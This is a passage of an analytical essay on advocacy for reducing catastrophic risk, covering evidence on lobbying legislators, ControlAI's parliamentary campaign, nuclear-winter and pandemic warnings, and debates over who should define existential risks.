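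The experiment measured access and provides almost no evidence about policy. Nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups, and several offices that cosponsored it had never answered the emails.

These results probably apply to catastrophic risk better than the others do, because a scheduler's interest in donors depends little on the subject of the meeting. For a group with no donors to mention, two cold emails were enough to get a meeting in more than two offices out of five, but usually with a legislative assistant, a district director or someone more junior. Such meetings can still be useful. The person Nathan and Hyams interviewed about changing the wording of a directive had worked through an aide.

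### Stories, arguments and lobbyists

The best evidence on what to say in a conversation comes from door-to-door canvassing of voters. Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, studied canvassers who talked to 2,374 American voters about unauthorised immigrants or, for comparison, about something else. With one randomly chosen group, the canvassers listened without judging, told a story about an immigrant they knew, and asked about a time when someone had shown the voter compassion, before making their arguments. A second group heard the arguments without the stories, and a third had only a short chat about an unrelated topic.

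The conversations that included stories lasted about 11 minutes and shifted attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The share of pro-immigrant policies that voters strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%. The effect lasted at least four months. Arguments alone had no detectable effect. In two further experiments, on attitudes to transgender people, similar conversations shifted attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations in person and 0.04 by telephone.

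The essay on political will cites the doorstep canvassing experiments and concludes that one half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff will achieve "almost nothing". On this view, officials change their minds only after hearing the same message several times from independent people. Repetition may well help, but the experiments are weak evidence about officials. The canvassers were trying to change some of the strongest attitudes in American politics, whereas a legislator who has never thought about superintelligence has no old opinion to give up. Brazilian mayors changed a policy after a single session. However, a chief of staff has to consider a minister, a party and a budget, while a voter can change an opinion freely.

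Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer studied a situation closer to that of an advocacy group. Their paper *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023) reports on four experiments in which three lobbyists gave policy expertise to legislators in two American states. The lobbyists had no detectable influence on two public measures of the legislators' positions.

Contact may be better at helping officials do what they already want than at changing what they want, although a handful of studies on such different subjects cannot settle this. The mayors in Brazil already wanted more revenue when they were invited to a session, and the congressional offices had told the researchers what they needed, whereas the lobbyists were trying to influence the positions that legislators took.

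### ControlAI's first 70 briefings

ControlAI wants legislators to take a position that few of them had considered. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes the organisation's first meetings with British parliamentarians, from late 2024 to mid-May 2025. Just over a third of the parliamentarians sat in the House of Commons, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

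About 80–85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, and had mostly used ChatGPT for small tasks such as help with a speech. One aide thought it was "only good for chicken recipes". Hardly anyone had time to study AI. An MP typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and some peers have none. Nathan and Hyams's interviews included a similar complaint about lawmakers' "bandwidth". Some parliamentarians revealed certain beliefs only when questioned. One assumed that a company's board would stop it from building something unacceptably dangerous.

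García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, found that a stranger from an advocacy group lacks the authority to announce that AI could cause human extinction. The briefings for parliamentarians therefore started with a 2023 statement in which Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Some parliamentarians were visibly surprised to see that the people building the technology had signed. Others suspected the companies of exaggerating to attract investors. García Martínez answered that scientists with no stake in the companies had signed too, and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out.

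The rest of the pitch dealt with the political risk of agreeing. ControlAI had commissioned a YouGov poll in which 87% of respondents wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them. García Martínez also brought newspaper articles, which parliamentarians often asked to keep, and compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must demonstrate safety first. Simple phrases such as "AI is grown, not built" helped, because politicians who support a campaign have to explain why in their own words.

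These are a practitioner's impressions. García Martínez advises keeping about 80% of a pitch the same and experimenting with the rest, but judged what worked from signs such as a parliamentarian writing something down. Such signs can't show whether the list of names, the poll or simply 45 minutes of polite attention made the difference.

One in three of the lawmakers ControlAI had met agreed to give public support when asked. People had warned the group at the outset that no lawmaker would sign such strong wording. Some of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees had also avoided talking about global catastrophe because they feared scaring senior officials. ControlAI's briefings are decent evidence that this caution can be excessive, at least with backbench legislators, who do not have to implement what they sign.

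The statement is also milder than its reputation. Its first paragraph reports what the laureates, scientists and company heads have said about extinction, which anyone at Level 0 could accept. The second claims that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and a legislator who signs that sincerely must be at or near Level 1. The third is a call for the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. Signing is public, so it goes beyond private belief, but it does not oblige anyone to push for anything afterwards.

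### From one in three to one in two

By 5 May 2026 ControlAI had 125 signatories in the UK. Westminster accounted for 93, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and the other legislatures for 32. The count comes from an Effective Altruism Forum post by lgonza and a co-author, who relied on ControlAI's reports and conversations with its staff. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and whose founders and members include ControlAI staff. The post discloses these ties and sources, and also that ControlAI had the chance to comment on a draft.

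lgonza and the co-author report that about 48.5% of politicians sign after a meeting. It would be easy to conclude that ControlAI had become much more persuasive since the days of one in three, but the two rates have different denominators. García Martínez counted all the lawmakers that ControlAI had met. The later rate leaves out politicians who already supported the cause before their meeting, as well as those who signed by email or in the room before the briefing began.

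If 100 lawmakers agree to a meeting, ten sign on arrival and 40 more sign afterwards, the signing rate is 50%. The later method excludes the ten who signed on arrival, which gives 40 out of 90, or 44%. Leaving out the easiest supporters therefore lowers the rate, so it cannot explain the increase. ControlAI may have improved its pitch. Lawmakers briefed in the first months also had another year to sign, AI was in the news more often, and García Martínez routinely asked each parliamentarian to suggest interested colleagues, who were presumably more receptive than average.

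Both rates also exclude legislators who ignored the emails or declined to meet. Those who agreed to a 45-minute meeting about AI risk were probably more inclined to worry about it, so the rates would be too high for Parliament as a whole.

Neither rate measures the effect of the briefing itself, and some politicians signed without one. If ControlAI held about 160 meetings, each with one lawmaker who was not yet a supporter, the 48.5% who signed would account for about 78 of the 125 signatures, and the other 47 or so would have come some other way. To measure the effect of a briefing, ControlAI could randomly split the legislators it has not yet approached into two halves, invite one half to meetings, send the other only the statement, and compare everyone invited with everyone not invited. The UK has more than a thousand parliamentarians and ControlAI plans to expand into every G7 country,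 so there are enough legislators for such a test.

### ControlAI and eight other British campaigns

The forum post compares ControlAI with eight other campaigns and concludes that its recruitment was the fastest or close to it. Greenpeace collected pledges from voters and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign from local councillors, rather than from parliamentarians, so the comparison below leaves both out. The yearly averages are calculated from the post's totals.

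| Campaign | Supporters | Time taken | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 |
| ControlAI | 125 members of UK legislatures | 16 months | 94 |
| People's Pledge (referendum on the EU) | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 192 MPs and 54 peers | 5.5 years | 45 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | about 50 signatories | 3 years | 17 |
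| Results UK (parliamentary groups) | more than 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 9 |
| Conservative Environment Network | more than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 9 |

ControlAI's ranking depends heavily on whom one counts. About 46 of its signatories were MPs, or 35 a year, which is the same rate as Zero Hour's and less than half that of the People's Pledge. The averages also favour newer campaigns, because the most sympathetic politicians tend to sign first. ControlAI's rate over 16 months ought therefore to be higher than Zero Hour's over five and a half years, even if the two were equally persuasive.

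lgonza and the co-author reply that the others started with advantages. The People's Pledge had a wealthy chairman, a friendly press and Boris Johnson's signature within ten days. The Big Ask could call on a staff of well over a hundred and about 200,000 people who wrote to their MPs, and it asked MPs only to sign an early day motion, a parliamentary petition that commits them to very little. ControlAI began with no contacts in Parliament and a cause that few people had heard of. These are fair points, though they rest on the writers' own ratings of how novel each cause was and how much each campaign asked.

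The claim that ControlAI had fewer resources than any comparable campaign goes too far. By the post's own estimates, ControlAI had about three people working on the UK's legislatures and Zero Hour had one or two. ControlAI recruited about 31 supporters per person a year, and Zero Hour recruited between 22 and 45. ControlAI seems to have done very well for a small group with an unfamiliar cause, and about as well as the campaign it most resembles. The post's recommendation that donors give ControlAI more money needs stronger evidence.

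### From signatures to law

Another reason the Big Ask is the most useful comparison is that legislation followed it. A climate change bill appeared in the government's programme 18 months after the campaign began, and became law in November 2008. ControlAI's supporters have obtained two debates in the House of Lords on superintelligence and extinction risk, and by May 2026 a committee had approved another in the Commons. Debates put ministers on record and make a subject respectable, but they do not change the law.

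The campaign has come closest to legislation with an amendment known as NC12. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed adding it to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 18 March 2026. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and the Welsh party Plaid Cymru sponsored it with him. NC12 would have made it possible for a minister to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, during an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or human life on a large scale. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* points out that it might also have become the first law anywhere to define superintelligence. In the text that ControlAI published as *Alex Sobel's amendment*, regulations "may confer" the shutdown power on the minister, so a government that disliked the idea could have left it unused.

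The Commons has since finished its work on the bill. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, a record of the final stages, shows that MPs rejected several other amendments before the third reading. One, which would have required a register of states that threaten British cyber security, lost by 258 votes to 151. It is unclear whether NC12 came to a vote. MPs never vote on many proposed amendments, and one without the government's support would have had little chance of passing.

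In Canada, one ControlAI employee met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and parliament then held a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. Andrea (2026), who testified for ControlAI, names seven witnesses. Two worked for the group, and a third, Connor Leahy, now directs its American operation. Others came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute, two nonprofits that have warned about advanced AI for years. The hearings show that one person can get a subject onto parliament's agenda. They are weaker evidence of what Canadian legislators think, because the witnesses were largely people who already agreed with ControlAI.

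ControlAI's other figures mostly measure activity. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers across all the countries where it works, along with more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. It now reports over 100 American briefings for members of Congress and staff, but as of May it had met only 18 members. It has also helped citizens send more than 195,000 messages to American officials. If British experience is a guide, few of these will change an official's mind. Supporters in the UK sent over 10,000 emails, which by ControlAI's estimate produced between five and ten signatures, at best one for every thousand emails.

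None of these accounts mentions a law or binding rule that resulted from the briefings. Less than two years is a short time to expect one, and lgonza and the co-author accept that much remains to be seen. But the campaign has brought legislators to Level 0 or 1 on the four-level scale, and a few, such as Sobel, to Level 2.

### Ministers hear mostly from industry

ControlAI has concentrated on backbench MPs and peers, while AI companies concentrate on ministers, who decide most of what becomes law in Britain. From government disclosures for the last quarter of 2024 and all of 2025, lgonza and the co-author counted 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its allies, while ControlAI had about one. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI, held 314 of the industry meetings, around five a week, and industry outnumbered everyone else there by 8.7 to one.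 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings with the department, while everyone outside industry combined had 28. These figures are not fully consistent, since 28 times 8.7 is about 244 rather than 314, but industry is far ahead either way.

The pattern in Brussels was similar in 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. The essay on political will quotes a count by Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors corporate lobbying. Of 97 meetings on AI with senior people at the European Commission, 84 were with industry (including ten with Google), 12 with civil society and one with academics.

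These figures cannot show how much more attention industry gets overall, because meetings with ministers differ from briefings for backbenchers and nobody publishes a count of MPs' meetings. Meeting companies is also part of a minister's job. Neither the 160 briefings nor the 530 meetings are enough to show that British policy changed as a result. The lobbyists whom Camp and colleagues studied also had access to legislators, but it did not visibly change the legislators' positions.

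Industry's contact with government differs from ControlAI's in ways the experiments suggest are important. Companies repeatedly meet the people who can act on what they hear. They also bring investment and jobs, which ministers already want, much as the mayors in Brasília wanted revenue. A group that asks for limits on AI has to offer something ministers want as much, or win over so many legislators and voters that ministers cannot ignore them.

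## Which audiences besides legislators have to be reached?

Legislators can ban, fund or require something, but other people have to carry out the decision. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* offers the guess that about 100 people worldwide set the direction of AI policy, and that another 1,000 or so around them, including advisers, think-tank staff and leading journalists, largely determine the outcome.

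### What each audience can do

Advocates also have to reach the officials who enforce laws. One essay cites the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, which has so far led to hardly any strong enforcement. The EU's AI Act could be enforced just as weakly if the officials in charge of it don't see why it matters.

Diplomats can negotiate commitments that bind many governments at once, which no parliament can do alone. These commitments also need enforcement. Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues (2019), in *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases*, note that the Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and kept building an extensive weapons programme. The treaty had no means of verification, and American intelligence officials learned of the programme only in the early 1990s.

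Scientists and engineers can change their own practice without waiting for a law. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, gave Anthropic its highest score, 35%. It estimates that a company that adopted every good practice already used in the industry would score 59%. The essay suggests that engineers build a shared library of safety techniques, because a small company's safety team may have only a handful of people and each company now repeats the others' work. In biology, some of the experts Schoch-Spana and colleagues interviewed wanted better laboratory safety training, more caution in funding risky experiments, and support for whistle-blowers.

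Journalists influence which subjects the public and politicians think about. Research on agenda-setting suggests that an issue becomes a priority after it has appeared repeatedly, in several outlets and from several people. One bioterrorism expert helped reporters by writing and rehearsing questions with them, so that the main point would fit into a short news segment.

Religious and civic groups can reach people who would ignore a scientist or a campaigner. In 1983 the US Catholic bishops issued a pastoral letter that accepted nuclear deterrence only conditionally, which made the subject a matter of conscience for churchgoers. More recently the G20 Interfaith Forum told a United Nations consultation on AI that human disempowerment "seems extremely likely on our current course". There is little evidence on how far such statements change believers' views.

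People who work at AI companies can press for change from inside. Chief executives have unusual access to heads of state. Employees can sign statements, object when a company weakens a safety pledge, or resign publicly, and officials who distrust the companies may still listen to their employees. The essay presents this as a promising use of effort but describes no case in which it changed a company's policy.

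### Nuclear winter and *The Day After*

In the early 1980s five scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, modelled how a nuclear war might affect the climate. Several of them had studied dust storms on other planets. They reasoned that burning cities would send up smoke and soot, which would spread around the Earth within a week or two and block sunlight. In many of their simulations, wars of several thousand megatons cut daylight to a few per cent of normal and lowered land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. Harvests would fail even in countries no bomb had hit.

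The organisers of a Washington conference on nuclear winter hired a public relations agency six months ahead, according to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a critical account. On 30 October 1983, the eve of the conference, Carl Sagan described the findings in *Parade*, a Sunday supplement. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* puts its circulation at more than 10 million. The scientific paper did not come out until December.

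The scientists gave the existing peace movement credibility it had lacked. Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate* reports that Randall Kehler, who coordinated the campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals, said nobody could dismiss the new study as activists' rhetoric. But some of the scientists' colleagues came to see it as advocacy. Sagan had gone to the public before peer review was complete, and was well known for opposing nuclear weapons. The study's main scenario assumed a war of 5,000 megatons, while a companion study by biologists used 10,000 because they "wished to impress decision-makers". In 1986 two other climate scientists argued that "nuclear autumn" would be a better name than "nuclear winter", though they agreed that the effects would be serious.

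Scientists also risked their funding and careers by speaking up. Three of the five scientists worked for NASA, which threatened to withdraw their research money because it feared antagonising the Reagan administration. A contractor told Schoch-Spana and colleagues that a NASA administrator had called him the night before a 1982 conference and told him not to present his results. Another interviewee lost a grant from the Defense Nuclear Agency. Some scientists found money from foundations instead. Interviewees thought that junior scientists who spoke out on nuclear policy would ruin their careers, and that tenured professors ran less risk.

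The Pentagon was slow to respond to the idea of nuclear winter. In 1985, American planners still did not consider how much smoke and dust an attack on a given target would create, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter*. But Ronald Reagan took up the idea in public. In a February 1985 clip used by the documentary maker Retro Report, he cited "a great many reputable scientists" who thought a nuclear war would leave no victor.

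Popular accounts often give more credit to *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. Reagan watched a tape of it at Camp David on 10 October 1983, six weeks before it aired. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for that day, he called it "very effective" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". But he concluded that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war". A writer at Gizmodo takes this to mean that the film strengthened Reagan's belief in his tough policy. The diary fits that reading better than the idea that the film changed his mind, although it could have made him more anxious to avoid war without changing his policy.

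In January 1984 Reagan gave a speech that was noticeably more conciliatory towards Moscow, but the film is only one of several possible causes:

- In February 1982 Reagan had received his first full briefing on American nuclear war plans. It predicted up to 80 million American losses after a Soviet attack, according to the History News Network's *Reagan's Nuclear War Briefing Declassified*.
- In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, a command exercise so realistic that some Soviet officials may have feared a real attack. A week after it ended, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington ought to reassure them. The same day he discussed a private channel to Moscow with his secretary of state, according to Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021).
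- Reagan may not have needed much persuading. Enck (2021) finds that he wanted peace with the Soviets as early as 1981. Enck believes that Able Archer affected his policy, but could not establish exactly when his attitude changed.

In *Did the world almost end in 1983?*, Ambinder credits Able Archer "and a few other events". Nobody can separate the effect of a film from that of a war scare that came a month later.

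The evidence is better for Mikhail Gorbachev, because he said himself that nuclear winter had influenced him. Schoch-Spana and colleagues date one such statement to a meeting with Reagan in 1988. By then the two men had signed their treaty on intermediate-range missiles, so Gorbachev was explaining a policy after the fact, and in terms that reflected well on him. No independent record from the time confirms or contradicts his account. In a 1984 report, reproduced in The Black Vault's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter, December 1984*, American intelligence analysts admitted that they did not know what Soviet leaders privately thought of the theory.

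### The treaty to ban nuclear weapons

The prospect of nuclear winter also gave countries without nuclear weapons a reason to care about wars between other countries. One interviewee remembered a 1989 presentation at the UN General Assembly that alarmed the delegates, especially those from non-combatant countries and the Southern Hemisphere. Two decades later, diplomats from such countries began to act on this concern.

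Their campaign changed the subject and venue of disarmament talks, which had mostly dealt with deterrence and the balance of forces. The nuclear powers could claim to be the experts on those topics. In 2013 and 2014, Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences on how nuclear explosions affect people, hospitals, the climate and food supplies. Doctors, climate scientists and the Red Cross had more authority than generals on these effects. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition founded in 2007, united hundreds of organisations behind a single demand for a ban. Baum was getting to know diplomats at the United Nations in the same period.

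States usually negotiate disarmament treaties at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus, so any nuclear-armed member can block a treaty. Supporters of a nuclear weapons ban therefore went to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against, Singapore abstained, and the nuclear-armed states stayed away. The treaty bans its members from developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017. The Holy See was among the first to ratify the treaty, which came into force in January 2021.

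None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty, and neither have most of the allies they protect, so it has not required anyone to dismantle a warhead. Its supporters hope it will stigmatise nuclear weapons, as the 1997 ban on landmines stigmatised mines even among some governments that never signed it. Critics reply that stigma works mainly on governments that answer to voters, and several nuclear-armed governments do not. The campaign is good evidence that diplomats and civic groups can make a treaty over the objections of the great powers, but much weaker evidence that such a treaty makes nuclear war less likely.

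The essay on political will recommends ICAN as a model for groups that worry about AI. It proposes that they agree on one demand, and says the choice of demand may matter less than the agreement. ICAN's experience suggests that the choice matters a good deal, because a demand that most countries can support without giving anything up may be one that the few countries with the dangerous technology will refuse. A treaty against superintelligence could likewise pass the General Assembly without covering the countries where the leading laboratories are.

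### How to warn about the worst pandemics

Schoch-Spana and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security studied how to warn people about global catastrophic biological risks, which they described as biological events that could harm all of humanity or radically change the course of civilisation. In 2017 they interviewed 44 experts from 11 countries and 19 disciplines, including biologists, public health officials and historians of plague. In 2018 they spoke to another 20 people who had helped raise the alarm about nuclear winter (seven), bioterrorism (seven) and climate change (six).

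The experts disagreed about which risks they should warn about. Most thought first of natural pandemics such as the Black Death and the 1918 influenza. Those who knew biotechnology worried more about engineered pathogens, since no natural disease had ever come close to ending the human species. One argued that an event that killed fewer than five billion people would be "not existential", though still well worth working on. Many disliked the term "existential", which they found clumsy, alarmist and hard to translate.

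They had clearer ideas about how to approach particular audiences:

- A finance minister will respond to lost jobs and output more than to deaths.
- Security officials are used to thinking about worst cases, and will want to know whether a pandemic could destabilise a border or a regime.
- Politicians want a short list of points and the effect on their own district.
- Local doctors and health officials may join in when they hear that their everyday skills would be valuable in a disaster.

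Poorer countries were the hardest audience to reach. Several interviewees thought the whole subject sounded like a rich country's worry, and one imagined people replying, "we care that our kids are dying from infectious diseases". AI meets similar resistance. Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, reported after a summit in Delhi that many people in global policy circles see "artificial general intelligence" as an American imperialist idea. For diseases, at least, there is a good answer, because a clinic or laboratory that can detect cholera early will also help to detect a new pandemic. Pointing out such co-benefits was the interviewees' most common recommendation for gaining interest.

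A minority disagreed. One of them compared ordinary outbreaks to a rainy day in Florida and a global catastrophe to a major hurricane, and warned that if advocates present the two as the same problem, nobody will pay to prepare for the hurricane. This is a weakness of Baum's advice to attach risk reduction to existing aims. Better clinics would help against most natural outbreaks, but they might do little about a pathogen designed to evade treatment.

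People who warned about bioterrorism in the 1990s tried to make the threat tangible. One carried a bottle of harmless white powder into talks with politicians to show how easily anthrax could pass through security. The secretary of defense held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television to show how small an amount of anthrax would endanger a city. Others led senior officials through a simulated smallpox attack. One called his method "hurt 'em and heal 'em", meaning he frightened an audience and then told it what to do.

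Events did more than any of these efforts to get policymakers' attention. One interviewee had struggled to get appointments with senior congressional staff, but the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, congressional offices began calling him. Another thought the anthrax letters sent that autumn, which killed five people, had achieved more than his own efforts. People who have already prepared proposals and made contacts are better placed to use such moments. Tommy Thompson, the health secretary, had not had time to learn the subject, and wrongly said on television that anthrax could spread through water.

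The study ends with a dozen recommendations for making the risk concrete and present, showing that something can be done about it, and building a wider and more international community of scientists to study it. Schoch-Spana and colleagues recommend using "pandemic" to stand for the whole category and not relying on the most extreme scenarios, which can make people feel helpless.

This advice is sensible, but nobody had tested it. The interviewees were experts and campaigners, so the study records what people who give warnings believe about those who receive them. All three historical cases were warnings that became famous, and the study didn't compare them with warnings that failed. Some of the advice also conflicts with later experience. ControlAI won over many lawmakers with briefings that opened with the extreme scenario of human extinction. The advice to say "pandemic" dates from March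 2019, a year before Covid-19 made the word familiar to everyone and, in some countries, politically divisive.

### What 1,534 submissions to the UN mentioned

The 1,534 submissions to the UN Global Dialogue, many from civic groups, professional bodies and public agencies, offer a rough view of what these audiences choose to raise when asked. CeSIA, the essay author's think tank, had searched them only for exact words. A commenter called cloud objected that many submissions discussed the extreme risks in other words, and had an AI model check each one for concern about loss of control. The author then went back to the submissions that CeSIA had tagged as about AI pursuing its own goals.

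| What the submissions contained | How it was counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cyber" | exact word | 518 | 34% |
| A call for "red lines" | CeSIA's count | over 200 | at least 13% |
| Concern about loss of control or similar | AI model, for the critic | 108 | 7% |
| Biological risk | CeSIA's count | 32 | 2% |
| "superintelligence" | exact word | 15 | 1% |
| "artificial general intelligence" | exact words | 15 | 1% |
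| Extinction, human disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence | author, with an AI model | about 9 | 0.6% |
| "takeover" | exact word | 1 | 0.1% |

The author accepted that the search for "takeover" had been too narrow and added the critic's 7% to the essay's notes as a correction, but kept the claim that fewer than 1% of submissions explicitly describe the danger as existential. Both figures can be right, because a group may fear that people will lose control of an AI system without expecting extinction to follow. Besides the usual campaigners, the 7% included some unexpected organizations, such as the African Union and South Korea's AI Safety Institute.

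The author interprets the low numbers as self-censorship and gives one good example. About ten organisations, most of which had signed a public call for red lines on AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation that named no specific risk. They feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would dismiss the whole submission. CeSIA debated for two weeks whether to sign, then sent its own. But counting words cannot distinguish groups that are keeping quiet from groups that are not worried or that care more about fraud or jobs. Groups that are keeping quiet need encouragement to speak, while the others would need persuading.

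### Who should define the risks?

So far the researchers have decided what the risk is, and the question has been how to get others to act on it. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021), who worked in the field at research centres in Oxford and Cambridge, object to that arrangement.

They criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which they trace to Bostrom. It combines three ideas. Transhumanism holds that becoming something more than human is valuable. Total utilitarianism says that we should maximise total well-being, so more happy lives are better. Strong longtermism says that the effects of our actions on the distant future can matter most. One of Bostrom's definitions counts failing to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. Living fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology would then be an existential catastrophe,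 as would extinction in a nuclear war.

Cremer and Kemp object that few people hold this view, though they do not claim to have shown that it is false. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broad family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% of respondents were men. The field's money also comes from few sources. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy, a foundation set up by two billionaires, had given $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness and $196 million for work on risks from AI. It also funded the Johns Hopkins study, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center for Health Security makes recommendations for heightening awareness and motivating action* (2019).

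The values affect the recommendations. Someone who thinks humanity must reach technological maturity will tend to recommend making advanced AI safe, while someone who doesn't may prefer to stop building it. Bostrom has discussed a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, so that the authorities could stop anyone about to misuse a catastrophic technology. Some people would accept that for safety, and others would consider it a catastrophe in itself. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of which futures are worth having. They also want citizens' assemblies to examine policies before governments adopt them.

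Two of their arguments are easy to confuse. One is that a more diverse group will judge the risks better. The other is that people who will bear a risk, or the cost of preventing it, are entitled to a say in the decision.

The claim about judgement rests partly on work by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed in a mathematical model that a diverse group of problem solvers can outperform a group of the best individuals. A simpler identity, which Page has also used, shows how this can happen with estimates:

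(error of the group's average)² = average of the members' squared errors − variance of their estimates

Suppose the true probability of some disaster is 30%, and two experts both say 10%. Their average is wrong by 20 percentage points. Two outsiders then join and both say 50%. Each is as wrong as the experts, but the average of all four is 30%. If the outsiders had said 90%, the average would have been 50%, also wrong by 20 points, so the extra diversity would not have helped. Outsiders help when their mistakes offset the experts' mistakes and are not too large.

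It is hard to say whether that holds for existential risk, because nobody knows the true probabilities or can check whose estimates are closer. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that Hong and Page's theorem was too trivial to support conclusions about real groups of people. Cremer and Kemp also cite evidence that democracies seem to avoid famines and fight fewer wars, and that members of citizens' assemblies often become more concerned about climate change as they study it. But American voters did not reward presidents for disaster preparedness that saved many times its cost. Cremer and Kemp note that critics find the public too cautious about nuclear power, and Baum also thinks mobilised citizens were mistaken about it. Including more people would probably catch some errors that a small circle of similar people would miss, but also introduce some new ones.

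The claim about legitimacy holds even if the experts are correct. If a government wants to watch everyone to prevent a catastrophe, those people have a right to be heard. A research centre with staff from every continent and class might make better forecasts, but nobody would have authorised it to decide for the rest of humanity. Citizens' assemblies come closer to having that authority, although an assembly in one country cannot speak for people elsewhere, and no assembly can include people who are not yet born.

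Defenders of the field argue that researchers only advise and do not decide. Cremer and Kemp reply that researchers' ideas have reached a British prime minister and appeared in a report by the UN secretary-general, and that a think tank passes their advice to the British government. Defenders also argue that almost everyone opposes extinction, whatever they think of transhumanism. Cremer and Kemp largely accept this, and suggest that researchers who want to avoid disputes about values could study extinction alone. The philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what future it wants. Cremer and Kemp answer that people cannot tell which dangers threaten humanity's potential before they decide what that potential is.

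A more practical reply is to argue without relying on the disputed values, as in Baum's advice on existing aims and the cost-benefit case associated with Shulman and Thornley. This approach avoids much of the criticism, at least for measures few people would mind, such as food reserves or better detection of disease. It does not help with a ban on a technology or with mass surveillance, where people would disagree about what was worth giving up even if they agreed about the danger.

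## Why does the risk of totalitarianism interest some conservatives, and does it make them support action?

In the 2015 question session, a participant told Baum that totalitarianism seemed at least as likely as a catastrophe from AI. Baum had no confident estimate for either, but agreed that people in the field should keep totalitarianism in mind. He called it a delicate risk because it "points directly to the highest bastions of power". In the same answer, he said that this risk resonates with some conservatives who might dismiss other risks.

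This is one practitioner's impression. Baum cited no survey, did not say how many conservatives he had in mind, and did not claim that their interest led them to support anything. Researchers could test this directly by describing several catastrophes to a random sample of conservatives, including a permanent dictatorship in some of the descriptions, and asking how concerned they are and how strongly they support particular measures.

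Examples of conservatives dismissing other catastrophic risks are easy to find. The American Spectator's *Risky Business*, a review of the 2008 essay collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, opens with the famines that Paul Ehrlich wrongly predicted for the 1970s, then turns to a 1975 Newsweek article about global cooling and to nuclear winter. One exception is the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, which published a book on the economics of such risks, *Apocalypse Next* (2024).

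The economist Bryan Caplan, who wrote a chapter on totalitarianism for the collection that the Spectator reviewed, fits Baum's description well, except that he is a libertarian. In a post on Econlib (2008), he wrote that the book had not scared him and that, of the dangers it covered, only nuclear war concerned him. Yet he put the chance of a long-lasting totalitarian world government at 5%, and thought most people underestimated it.

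### Why a lasting tyranny counts as an existential risk

A dictatorship can kill millions without threatening humanity's whole future. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) classed a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years as a horrible but "endurable" disaster, because humanity could eventually recover. The risk becomes existential if the regime can last.

Bostrom described two forms that global totalitarianism might take. A fundamentalist religious or ecological movement could come to dominate the world and use surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt, permanently ending technological progress. Or progress could continue under an intolerant world government that allowed only a small part of the good that progress made possible. A few people could set up such a government if they controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals. Bostrom thought a permanent halt to progress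 was much less likely than sudden extinction, but gave scenarios like the second a substantial probability.

Toby Ord has a less demanding test, quoted in *Risks of stable totalitarianism* by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good. He counts a tyranny as an existential catastrophe if it destroys nearly all of humanity's chances of a good future, even if it doesn't last millions of years or escape is possible. If those chances survive its fall, he considers it a dark age instead.

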